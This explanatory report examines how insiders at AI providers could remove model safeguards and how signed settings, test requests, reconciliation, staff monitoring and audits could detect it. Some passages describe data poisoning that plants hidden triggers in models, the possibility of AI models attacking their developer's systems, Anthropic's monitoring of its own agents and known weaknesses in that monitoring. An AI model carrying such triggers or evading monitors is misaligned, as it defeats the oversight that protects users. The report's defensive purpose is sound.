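Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records every production release of the server software in a public log and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. The log is append-only. Each new entry changes a fingerprint of the whole log, so altering an old entry would produce a log that no longer matched the copies outsiders had kept. An iPhone sends requests only to servers whose attested software appears in the log. Readers of Grok's published system prompt had no comparable way to check that Grok was running on that prompt.

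Apple also designed the system so that an attacker can't easily steer one person's requests to a chosen server. A corrupt insider at an AI provider might want to send a paying customer's requests to a server with weaker safeguards.

Apple can leave the checking to the iPhone because its owner wants the protection. But a customer who has bribed someone to remove a safeguard would willingly use an unauthorized server, so an AI provider needs its key service to do the checking. It also needs an outside auditor who can confirm that the key service follows the public log.

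Providers may not want to publish their classifiers, since attackers could practice on them, but they could publish only the fingerprints and let an auditor examine the software in private. They could do the same for the exemption register by publishing a fingerprint of each new entry combined with a long random number, which would prevent outsiders from guessing the customer's name. An auditor who later saw the full register could confirm that nobody had added, altered or backdated an entry.

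### What providers had adopted by late 2026

Running a model inside attested, protected hardware is called confidential inference, and by late 2026 several companies offered it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open version for ordinary hardware, names Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute as early industry efforts. Meta uses a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, which, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, runs models in protected virtual machines and relies on Intel to verify them. Google Cloud rents protected machines with AI chips to customers who want to build their own service.

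Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to let outsiders verify in this way what software serves its main models. A LessWrong post from late 2025, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, gave about a 70 percent chance that both would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

Most of these products exist to protect customers' privacy, which can work against safeguards. Meta promises that nobody, including Meta, can read the WhatsApp messages its system processes. If a provider made that promise for a powerful general model, its staff couldn't review suspicious conversations or look for misuse spread over many sessions. The provider could still run the classifier inside the protected hardware and receive a count of what it blocked, but that might not be enough if its defense relies heavily on people reading logs.

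Anthropic's own work in 2026 was broader and more conventional. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back, which most had done by early summer.

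| Anthropic's measure | How it could hinder a corrupt removal |
|---|---|
| Fewer people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data | Leaves a buyer fewer useful insiders to approach |
| Internal services verify each other's identity | Makes it harder to send requests straight to a model, around its classifiers |
| Retirement of old configurations and shared services | Removes forgotten settings that an insider could use |
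| Closer observation of what machines are doing | Makes a change to a running server more likely to show up |
| Computing clusters block outbound traffic by default | Makes it harder to connect an outsider to an internal model, but does nothing about ordinary customer accounts |

The right-hand column is inferred. Anthropic's stated concerns were theft, attacks by its own models, and outsiders using AI models to break into its systems. Anthropic did not say how many accounts had lost access or how many kept it, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

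The effort also failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense for them, the configuration of the test environment. As rud.is notes, Anthropic stated in its August risk report that its weight security is still not built to withstand sophisticated insiders, and that no leading AI developer currently meets that standard. thezvi quotes a more ambitious goal, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI models search them for concerning behavior by insiders, among other things.

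### RAND's advice on access to weights

The best-known outside recommendations come from *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts on security and AI. The paper advises developers to keep copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access to the weights. Most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted permission to read its weights, so staff can use interfaces that let them run the model but make copying it difficult.

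RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for the top two of its five security levels, which are meant to withstand governments' hacking operations. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize the requirements, the hardware must resist physical attacks, the weights' encryption key must be created and kept inside the protected environment, and auditors must have examined the software that runs there.

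These measures would strengthen several parts of the chain, but RAND deliberately limited its study to the theft and copying of weights, leaving out tampering with models and misuse of legitimate interfaces. A provider could therefore follow all of RAND's advice on theft and still have an employee who can single-handedly switch off a classifier.

### Three design rules

A provider can have all of these defenses and still design the safeguards badly. Signed software will still apply a dangerous setting if its programmers included one. Three rules would prevent most of these problems.

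Safeguards should be on by default, and only a signed, expiring exemption should turn them off. A team that forgets to request an exemption will soon notice that its legitimate work is blocked and ask why, whereas if staff had to switch the classifiers on for each new product, a team that forgot would leave its product unprotected and users would probably never complain. Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument in 1975 under the name fail-safe defaults. Exemptions should expire so that a forgotten one doesn't leave the safeguards off indefinitely.

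The setting that turns off blocking must not be able to turn off logging, or removing a safeguard will also hide the removal, as happened in the human-feedback gap. A separate service, run by different people, should record each request and which safeguards were active when the model answered it. If a customer has good reasons not to let the provider keep their conversations, the provider can keep the status of the safeguards without the text, so an auditor can at least see that a classifier was off.

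Anthropic's internal monitoring did not fully meet this standard in August 2026. The company acknowledged that there were some simple ways to disable the system, which it described only in the unredacted version of its risk report. Earlier in the year, a staff member of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring. According to rud.is, this person found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

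The service should stop answering when its safety classifier fails. Otherwise, anyone who can take the classifier down can remove the safeguard, and the removal will look like a technical fault. Recording the failure is not enough; on one route that Bednar examined, the system logged when it couldn't verify the next machine in the chain but didn't stop the request.

This rule makes a service less reliable. Suppose a model and its classifier each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently. The model alone would be unavailable for about 9 hours a year. If the service also stops whenever the classifier does, the total rises to about 17.5 hours. A second, independent copy of the classifier would cut the extra downtime to less than a minute a year, though real copies often fail together because they run the same software. A provider can also send requests to an older, less capable model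 during an outage, so customers with ordinary questions still get answers.

### Test requests on every path

A provider still needs to check that the safeguards work in practice. It can do this by sending harmless test requests built to trigger a safeguard. A test passes only if the classifier blocks the request and the block appears in the log.

The provider has to run these tests on every traffic path. A path is the route a request takes to a model, including the product it comes from, the model that answers and any special flags it carries. Two requests to the same model can take different paths if only one has an internal-use flag.

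Suppose a provider has 200 paths and tests ten random ones each day. A path with a gap has a 5 percent chance of being tested each day, so the provider takes 20 days on average to find the gap, and sometimes much longer. The provider can do better with the same number of tests by shuffling all 200 paths, testing them in that order, and reshuffling at the end of the list.

| Schedule | Average time to find a gap | Chance that the gap is still open after 30 days |
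|---|---|---|
| Ten paths picked at random each day | 20 days | 21% |
| Ten paths a day from a reshuffled list | About 12 days | About 2% |
| All 200 paths every day | Within a day | None |

Two hundred automated requests a day cost almost nothing, so testing everything daily is the obvious choice. Sampling makes sense only for paths that need manual work, such as logging in to a vendor's platform as a contractor would.

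Anthropic's human-feedback gap lasted about 335 days. If its path had been on the list, the chance of ten random tests a day missing it for that long would have been about three in 100 million. Contractors produced an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a 20-day gap would have let through about 8 million instead of 133 million. Testing the path daily would have limited the total to about 400,000.

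But the path would probably not have been on the list, since Anthropic had overlooked the feedback platforms. Test requests sent through the public service would have passed every day because they did not carry the internal-use flag. The provider should therefore build the list from live traffic, as it should when checking the exemption register. Whenever a new combination of product, model and flags appears, the system should add it to the list and alert someone. Some tests should also come from real accounts on the vendors' platforms.

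Ordinary path tests would miss a corrupt exemption for one customer, since the classifiers would still work for everyone else. The provider can find it by sending a test request under each customer's settings every day, which would take 20,000 requests a day for 20,000 business customers. Every customer whose test request gets through should have an exemption in the register.

An insider could also try to keep the safeguards working only on test requests. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. Test requests should therefore vary in wording and come from ordinary-looking accounts, and the people who maintain the classifiers should not send them.

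Brief removals are harder to catch. If an insider switches off a safeguard for one hour, a daily test at a random time has about a 4 percent chance of falling within that hour. Testing all 200 paths every 15 minutes would catch the removal. This would take 19,200 requests a day, which is still a small number for a large provider, but more frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If a healthy classifier misses 2 percent of test requests, even daily tests on 200 paths will produce about four false alarms a day. The provider can send a different test request after each failure and raise the alarm only if both get through. If the misses are independent, this reduces false alarms to about one every 12 days.

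### What an insider could still do

Somebody must hold the signing keys and decide which software to approve. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the company's protections don't cover a malicious software image from the model's own provider, or a compromised administrator of the service that releases keys. The hardware will accept software without safeguards if the authorized key holders have signed it. A provider can require several key holders to act together, and can record each signature in a log that the key holders don't control. These measures make misuse harder and more visible, but the provider still has to trust the key holders as a group.

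An insider with access to a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and may be able to put the retrained version into service. If the servers run only weights with a signed fingerprint, the insider will have to get the new version approved, because any retraining changes the fingerprint. A separate team should test whether each version still refuses harmful requests before signing it.

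Such tests can miss a well-hidden change. Banerjee and Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* (2026) that security tools can flag altered code, but altered training data affects a model's learned behavior and may leave no obvious trace. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A model with such a trigger might refuse every test request and still comply with a customer who knew the right phrase. Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers have given less attention to tampering than to theft, and recommend tamper-proof logs, insider-threat programs, and checks on the training data.

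When partners run models on their own hardware, the provider may not be able to see what its safeguards are doing. NVIDIA has published a design that keeps the weights encrypted on a customer's premises, so the provider could build the classifier into the approved software and the customer couldn't easily remove it. But the customer decides what operational data the system may log, so the provider might know that the classifier was running but not what it had blocked. Anthropic had even less information about Claude Gov, a version of Claude with fewer refusals for national security work. Its February 2026 report says that users need security clearances and work on accredited government networks, and that Anthropic did not monitor their use. In such cases the partner has to run the test requests itself, and the provider has to decide how far to trust the results.

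Physical access is another weak point when the machines are in another company's data center. Cohere's *Security Model* excludes attacks that require deep physical access to the hardware, such as probing the chips. That company's data-center staff are therefore insiders too, although few of them would have the skill to carry out such an attack.

Confidential computing seems to slow chips only slightly. NVIDIA reports that its chips reach up to 98 percent of their normal performance with it switched on. At that rate, which is the manufacturer's own best figure, a provider with 10,000 chips would need about 200 more to make up the difference. A zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware, can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, but it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for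 Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

Engineering time is probably the larger burden. Leading providers use several cloud companies, whose security varies, and they keep adding new data centers. If a provider leaves a few older servers unprotected, an insider can use those. Signed settings, separate logging and daily test requests need no special hardware, so a provider can introduce them everywhere first, then add attestation on machines that support it.

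## How would a corrupt removal be detected, and who would report it?

Signed settings and test requests produce records, which are useful only if somebody compares them with what the provider approved. This comparison, which accountants call reconciliation, is the most direct way to find a safeguard removed without permission. It can't find an exemption that a bribed approver granted, so a provider also needs audits and colleagues willing to speak up.

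### Matching every request to an exemption

When staff compare the exemption register with the settings in force, they see only whether the two match at that moment. Reconciliation also covers the time between these checks. Whenever a model answers with any safeguard reduced, the serving system records the account, the model, the time and which safeguards were on. A separate program then checks for an active register entry covering the request. If there isn't one, someone has to find out why.

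| Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | Possible corrupt cause |
|---|---|---|
| No entry at all | A new product inherited an old flag | Someone switched off the safeguard and skipped the paperwork |
| Entry has expired | A server used an old copy of the register | Someone kept a paying customer connected |
| User is not on the entry | The customer replaced a tester | Someone added a buyer to an honest customer's exemption |
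| More safeguards off than approved | One setting controls two classifiers | Someone widened the scope after approval |
| The model answered but left no record | The logging service failed | Someone turned off logging |

If a provider serves a million such requests a day and 99.95 percent of them match, 500 will not. A few causes usually account for most of the mismatches, since one wrong setting affects every request that uses it. Staff can therefore group the mismatches by account and setting and investigate each group rather than each request. The investigator should not be anyone who owns or approved the exemption, and should not close a case as a mistake without finding out who made the change and why.

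Anthropic's human-feedback gap would have produced about 400,000 mismatches on an average day if the register had contained no entry for that traffic. With a blanket exemption for "internal use", every request would have matched. Reconciliation therefore works only if register entries are narrow.

### Logs that the insider can't edit

An insider who can delete log records can hide any mismatch. The separately run logging service should therefore keep its records in storage that the serving system's engineers can add to but not change or delete.

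The provider also needs a way to notice missing records. Another team, such as billing, usually keeps its own count of the model's answers. If the billing team counted 10 million answers yesterday and the safeguard log holds 9,996,000 records, 4,000 answers have no record. Billing may not include internal traffic, so the provider would have to count those answers separately, using the machines that run the models.

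How long the provider keeps records also matters. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, and it caught several attacks that used compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time. But frauds by employees typically go undetected for about a year. A provider that discovers a corrupt exemption after 12 months, and keeps conversations for 30 days, can read only the last month of the customer's activity.

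The record of which safeguards were on contains none of the customer's text, so the provider can keep it for much longer. At 200 bytes a record, a billion requests a day would fill about 73 terabytes a year, which costs a large provider very little. Even several years later, the provider would at least know when a corrupt exemption began and how heavily the customer used it.

Reconciliation cannot detect a corrupt removal when the approval itself is corrupt. Suppose a bribed reviewer approves a false application and a careless colleague adds the second signature. The register then holds a valid entry, and every request matches it. The insiders who approved improper appeals at Amazon would have passed this kind of test. Reconciliation is still useful because it forces a corrupt insider to file an application, name a purpose and put a colleague's name on the approval, all of which an auditor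 can check later.

### Watching the staff

Many large companies run software that learns how each employee normally works and raises an alarm when something changes. It might flag an engineer who logs in at night, or a reviewer who keeps opening one customer's file. Coinbase caught some of its support agents because they opened records without a business reason.

Because corrupt employees are rare, a detector that sounds very accurate can still flag mostly honest ones. Suppose a provider has 5,000 staff, of whom five are corrupt, and a detector that catches 90 percent of corrupt staff and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. It will flag four or five corrupt employees and about 50 honest ones, so anyone it flags is about 92 percent likely to be innocent.

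| Who triggers an alarm | Corrupt staff flagged | Honest staff flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone flagged among all 5,000 staff | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Anyone flagged among the 200 who can weaken a safeguard | 4.5 | 2 | 70% |
| Anyone among all 5,000 whom two independent checks both flag | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |

The second row assumes that all five corrupt employees are among the 200. This is reasonable if the provider is looking only for people who sell safeguard removals, because only those 200 have the access needed to remove safeguards. Giving fewer people that access therefore makes monitoring more accurate and bribery harder. The third row assumes that the second check is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. Looking for unexplained mismatches in the register would be a good second check, because they are unrelated to the hours somebody works.

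One investigator could look into the fifty-odd alarms in about half a year, at 20 hours each. But if the detector reassessed staff independently every month, it would flag about 570 honest people at least once in a year. Staff who have seen colleagues wrongly accused may become less willing to report anything. The provider should therefore start by quietly checking records, and interview someone only if it finds a reason there.

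The 90 percent figure is optimistic, because a bribed reviewer who approves one extra customer during office hours does nothing that looks unusual. A detector that caught only 30 percent of corrupt staff would flag one or two of them, along with the same 50 honest ones. Few providers could measure the true figure, because they have hardly any known cases to test against.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows how many alarms such a system can produce. It looks for misbehaving models rather than corrupt staff, but the problem of sorting through many alarms is similar. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that a model checking the agents' actions raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, another tool summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, according to rud.is, the number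 of cases researchers reviewed manually had risen to about 50 a week.

In tests, the first model caught between 91 and 100 percent of staged attacks. Anthropic had not tested the second model this way, so nobody knew how many real problems it was discarding. According to the February report, employees who had to approve an agent's commands before it ran them often missed even simple attempts to disguise a harmful one, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless. An investigator who clears 11 innocent people for every guilty one could become careless in the same way.

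### Vetting and aftercare

Governments have managed insiders for much longer than AI companies have, through what is called personnel security. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides personnel security measures into those an organization applies before it trusts someone, those it applies afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. Martin used to head the British government body that advises on protecting national infrastructure. The article is mainly about AI systems that turn against their users, but it covers human insiders first.

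Before trusting an applicant, an employer checks their identity, criminal record and work history, and sometimes looks for large debts or ties to criminals. Such vetting would have helped at the vendors that supplied Anthropic's feedback contractors. Martin and Mercer point out that the people who fine-tune AI systems are often poorly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown".

Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave*, an earlier version of the same article, that most known insiders developed hostile intentions only after joining. A provider could therefore vet staff again when they gain the power to grant exemptions.

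Aftercare means continuing to pay attention to people after the organization has trusted them. Managers notice when somebody is in trouble, and staff can raise concerns about a colleague confidentially. An AI provider could also offer an emergency loan to an engineer with gambling debts, or legal help to someone being threatened by a criminal. In the bribe-price formula, such help raises the amount a buyer has to offer, and it may be the only measure that works on an employee who is acting out of fear. Asking for help has to be safe, because if an engineer who admits to debts loses their access and their next promotion, others will hide their own debts.

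The evidence for all this is thin. Martin and Mercer call personnel security "an immature and somewhat neglected discipline" compared with cybersecurity, and say that practitioners still lack reliable signs that somebody is becoming an insider threat. Some personality traits, notably narcissism and psychopathy, are associated with a slightly higher risk, but the difference is too small to help pick out five people among 5,000.

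Warning signs that look obvious after a fraud may also be common among honest employees. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports that 84 percent of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral red flag. The survey covers only people who committed fraud, so it can't show how many honest employees behave the same way. Suppose a fifth of them do, and a provider has five corrupt employees and about 5,000 honest ones. If it investigated everyone with a red flag, it would look at about four corrupt employees and 1,000 honest ones.

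Vetting is still worth doing because it costs little compared with the damage a corrupt insider could do, and it keeps out some people who plainly shouldn't have access. But a provider shouldn't relax any other control just because its staff have passed vetting.

### What happens when auditors look

The evidence for audits is much better, because economists have tested them in randomized trials. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages, each building a road with public money. Government auditors normally examined about 4 percent of such projects, but officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned in advance that an audit was certain.

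Olken measured the missing money by comparing the cost the villages reported with an independent estimate of what the roads cost to build. His engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and checked local prices and wages. The gap was about 28 percent without the extra audits and about 19 percent with them.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of an audit deters theft, even where corruption is common. But almost a fifth of the spending was still missing when an audit was certain. An audit doesn't always lead to punishment, since auditors may find only poor paperwork. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the audits did little to discourage. Similarly, if auditors at an AI provider examined only customer exemptions, a corrupt insider could misuse evaluators' access instead.

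A provider can audit far more than 4 percent of its exemptions. If it has 300 live exemptions and an auditor needs half a day for each, auditing them all takes 150 working days, less than a year's work for one person. The auditor should repeat the reviewer's work instead of confirming that the form is complete. The auditor should also inspect the running system, as Olken's engineers inspected the roads themselves.

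In some villages, Olken also invited large numbers of residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average this made little difference. It reduced the missing money only where residents had a personal reason to take part and local leaders could not control the process. A provider should not expect much from only telling all its staff to "stay alert".

Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many factories to choose and pay private auditors to check their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also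 paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for airborne particle pollution were over the legal limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

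The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat's auditors also competed for small fees in a market where honest auditors lost business, whereas a large accounting firm has a reputation to protect. Still, AI providers mostly choose and pay the outside firms that check them. They could ask a regulator or industry body to assign the auditor, pay for audits through a common fund, and let a second firm repeat a sample of the work.

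The false readings in Gujarat suggest a test that a provider can run on its own data. If customers need a score of 70 to get an exemption, and far more of them score 71 than 69, reviewers may be adjusting scores to let them pass. Some reviewers will have done so out of kindness, but an auditor should first read the files of customers who barely passed.

### How fraud usually comes to light

The largest collection of cases comes from a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which asked its members about frauds by employees, managers and owners that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, and 45 percent of them involved corruption. The cases are not a random sample, and they exclude schemes that nobody discovered.

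Tips revealed 43 percent of the frauds, internal audits 15 percent and reviews by managers 13 percent. No other method accounted for more than 5 percent. The quickest methods found fewer cases.

| How the fraud came to light | Median time before discovery | Closest equivalent at an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months | Monitoring of staff behavior |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 7 months | Automatic checks on each request |
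| Account reconciliation | 8 months | Periodic comparison of logs and register |
| Tip | 12 months | A report from a colleague or customer |
| Internal audit | 12 months | Repeating the review of an exemption |
| External audit | 18 months | An outside auditor's visit |
| Notification by police | 24 months | An investigation into the customer |

This doesn't prove that monitoring makes discovery faster, since the frauds it catches may be conspicuous ones that would not have lasted anyway. But the pattern makes sense, because automated checks run all the time, while a tip comes only after somebody notices something and decides to report it. A provider needs both automated checks and tips, because the checks cover only what their designers thought to compare.

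The median fraud lasted 12 months. If the risk of discovery were the same every month, a fraud with that median would have an 84 percent chance of going undetected for its first 90 days, so many corrupt 90-day exemptions would expire before anyone found them.

Frauds involving collusion caused much larger losses, with a median of $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more, but they lasted 12 months in each group. People who work together can switch off more of the checks on one another, which may offset any greater chance that a shared secret gets out. For a provider, this suggests that collusion between a requester and an approver would be no easier to discover than a lone insider, and would probably give the buyer more.

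Frauds by more senior people cost more and lasted longer. Those by ordinary employees lasted 8 months, those by managers 14 and those by owners or executives 23. Senior people can explain away more questions, and fewer colleagues feel able to question them.

In the same survey, victims referred 54 percent of fraud cases to law enforcement. Among those that did not, 35 percent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. An AI provider whose business depends on a reputation for safety may fear bad publicity more than most.

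### Who would speak up

In the survey, employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. A customer who has bought a corrupt exemption won't report it, so a provider has to rely more on its own staff. The people most likely to know are an engineer who turned down the same bribe, an approver whom a colleague pressed to sign quickly, and an analyst who was told to ignore an alert. Outsiders can still help. An honest security firm may hear a rival boast about its access, and an outside tip led Anthropic to the contractors who had got into Mythos Preview.

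Organizations with a formal way to report fraud discovered it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, and lost a median of $100,000 rather than $150,000. Some of the difference probably comes from other controls that such organizations tend to have. But a reporting channel costs little, and a provider should open it to contractors, vendors' staff and customers. ACFE found that web forms and email are each now used more than the telephone to send tips.

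Many people bypass these channels, and the largest group of those who do, 32 percent, go first to their direct supervisor. That works badly if the supervisor is involved or wants to keep the customer. A provider should tell managers to pass on any report about safeguards within a day, and should let staff see that someone other than their manager has received it.

People stay silent mainly because they fear for their jobs. California addressed this for AI companies in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to silence them. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. An employee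 who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must leave that person out of the briefing.

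These protections would not cover every report of a corrupt exemption. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safeguards engineer would probably qualify, but a salesperson who saw a colleague take money might not, and the act does not cover contractors. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One improper exemption for a small hacking group might fall well short of that threshold.

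California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a crime, and bribing an employee to act against the employer's interests is usually a crime in the state. But few people who notice an odd setting know whether a bribe was involved, so they may not know whether the law protects them. A provider can remove that doubt by promising in writing not to punish anyone for an honest report about a safeguard, even if the law wouldn't protect them or they turn out to be wrong. It should extend the promise to vendors' staff through its contracts.

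### What providers admit about insiders

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic states that the security standard for its more capable models covers "non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders". The standard excludes sophisticated insiders because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Before the May 2025 amendment, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a government.

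Anthropic defines "sophisticated" by access, which makes the word misleading here. An engineer with standing access to the machines that handle the weights counts as sophisticated, even if a stranger offered them money only last week and they have no plan. The bribed employees at AT&T and Amazon were mostly ordinary people who happened to have the right tool, and a similar employee at Anthropic could fall outside the standard.

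The standard concerns theft of weights, so the exclusion does not show that employees can freely remove safeguards. Some controls on exemptions could be stronger than those on the weights. But the same staff, logs and monitoring protect both, so a company that does not expect to stop a well-placed employee from stealing a model should not assume it would stop one from granting a customer an exemption.

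The problem may also get harder. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes legitimate routes to its models' answers, for example by checking customers more strictly. The same pressure would make bribing insiders more attractive.

### What developers could report

Outsiders need information from developers to judge any of this. Delaney and colleagues list what they think developers should report about insiders, grouped by means, motive and opportunity.

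| Factor | What developers would report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much internal models help with weapons or cyberattacks, compared with public ones; whether they refuse clearly harmful requests from authorized staff |
| Motive | Background checks for high-risk jobs; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how the company identifies worrying behavior, and how many people it flagged |
| Opportunity: access | The rules for who can query, fine-tune or read the weights of each model; how many people are at each level; how many can use versions with reduced safeguards |
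| Opportunity: controls | Whether the company logs all use and looks for anomalies; limits on use; tasks that need several people's authorization; training against manipulation and coercion; confidential reporting channels |
| Opportunity: testing | Attempts to break in that simulate a malicious insider with powerful outside help; past breaches and the response to them |

The access counts are the most useful of these for detecting a corrupt removal. An auditor can check them against the developer's systems, and a rise from 40 people to 400 would be a clear warning. They would be more useful if developers also counted the people who can grant an exemption or edit the list of approvers, because those people may never use a model with reduced safeguards.

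The number of people flagged is much harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as evidence of safety when vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong, but a company whose detector never works will also report a low number. In the example with 5,000 staff, a working detector flags about 54 people, nearly all of them innocent, while a broken one flags nobody and makes the company look safer. Regulators should ask how the company tested its detector before they treat a low count as reassuring.

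Providers could also report how many requests with reduced safeguards reconciliation failed to match to a live exemption, how long staff took to explain these mismatches, and how many they never explained. To show that the process works, a provider could plant some false mismatches each quarter without telling the investigators, and report how many the investigators found. A provider that reported no mismatches should expect questions, because a large system that changes every day will nearly always produce some.

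## What if the company's own leaders approve the removal?

A provider could have a complete exemption register, randomly assigned approvers and signed settings, and still lose a safeguard because its chief executive wanted a contract. The approvers would sign, the servers would accept the signatures, and reconciliation would match every request to a valid entry. Internal controls are weakest against this kind of management override because the people who operate them work for the person who wants to override them.

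Financial auditors have long faced the same problem. International Standard on Auditing 240, which covers fraud, treats management override as a significant risk at every company, even one whose managers seem honest. It requires auditors to test accounting entries, look for bias in managers' estimates, and ask for the business reason behind unusual transactions.

An auditor of safeguards could do much the same. The auditor should first read any exemptions that someone entered by hand, outside the normal application process. The auditor should also read a year's risk assessments together, because each may be defensible on its own even if nearly all of them favor the largest customers. If a sales contract promises reduced logging, someone should be able to explain why the customer needs it.

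The collapse of the American phone company WorldCom shows how executives can override separation of duties. Its finance executives had staff record billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. Two of the accountants considered resigning over this, but they stayed and made the entries. Everyone the scheme needed worked under the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, uncovered the entries in 2002. She reported to Sullivan on most matters, and he asked her to postpone the audit, but she also had access to the board's audit committee and took the matter there.

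Two approvers at an AI provider would be in the accountants' position if the executive who wanted a change also controlled their careers. Choosing them from different departments wouldn't help if the chief executive wanted the change.

Leaders can also direct suspicion at others, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant when he blamed one of his developers for a leak. This lowers the probability of detection in the bribe-price formula. An executive with $30 million at stake and a 1 percent chance of getting caught has a bribe price of $300,000, no higher than the engineer's in the earlier example.

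### Policy, concession or bribe

Leaders approve reduced safeguards for different reasons, and most need no bribe.

Leaders make an open policy decision when they choose to give some customers fewer safeguards, record why, and tell the people responsible for checking such decisions. They need not make the decision public. A provider may have good reason to keep a vaccine laboratory's name confidential, as long as its board and safety staff know about the exemption.

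In an undisclosed commercial concession, leaders relax a safeguard to win or keep revenue for the company and hide the change from the people who should review it. In a corrupt bargain, a leader receives something personally, such as cash, shares in the customer's business or a future job.

| Evidence | Open policy decision | Undisclosed concession | Corrupt bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Written before the decision, with objections recorded | Missing, or written after the sale | May look normal |
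| Similar customers | Get the same terms | Get them only if they spend enough | Refused, unless they also pay |
| Who knows | Board, safety staff, sometimes the public | A few executives, sales staff and the customer | The executive and the customer |
| Where the benefit appears | The company's accounts, if anywhere | The company's accounts | The executive's finances or next job |

The order of events is often the best evidence of why an exemption was approved. Suppose a customer asks a provider to turn off logging, and the safety team refuses when the contract is worth $20 million but agrees when the offer reaches $100 million. An auditor should ask what else changed. It would be a good reason if the customer had also agreed to keep its own logs and let the provider inspect them, but if only the price changed, the provider sold the exemption.

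An auditor can look for concessions by comparing the exemption register with sales contracts, including side letters (separate agreements that change a contract's terms). The register should also record who first asked for each exemption. Executives often give instructions by phone or in meetings, so the register may otherwise list only two junior approvers.

The categories overlap when an executive's bonus depends on revenue, because the executive then gains personally from a concession, even though the payment is legal and comes from the employer. The rule that reviewers should earn nothing from a sale should therefore also cover any executive who can influence exemptions.

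A company can find a concession profitable even if it expects to pay for some of the damage. Suppose a contract would earn $100 million in profit, and leaders see a 5 percent chance that the concession becomes public and costs the company $1 billion. The expected cost is $50 million, so the deal looks worthwhile. Harm to anyone outside the company affects this calculation only if somebody can trace it to the company.

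A July 2026 allegation, attributed to a former Anthropic employee, that the company lowered safeguards for customers who committed to large contracts remains unconfirmed.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

There is much better evidence about a disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the current US administration calls the Department of War. The disagreement was about policy, not bribery, and both sides argued it largely in public.

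Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed work that Anthropic barred for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

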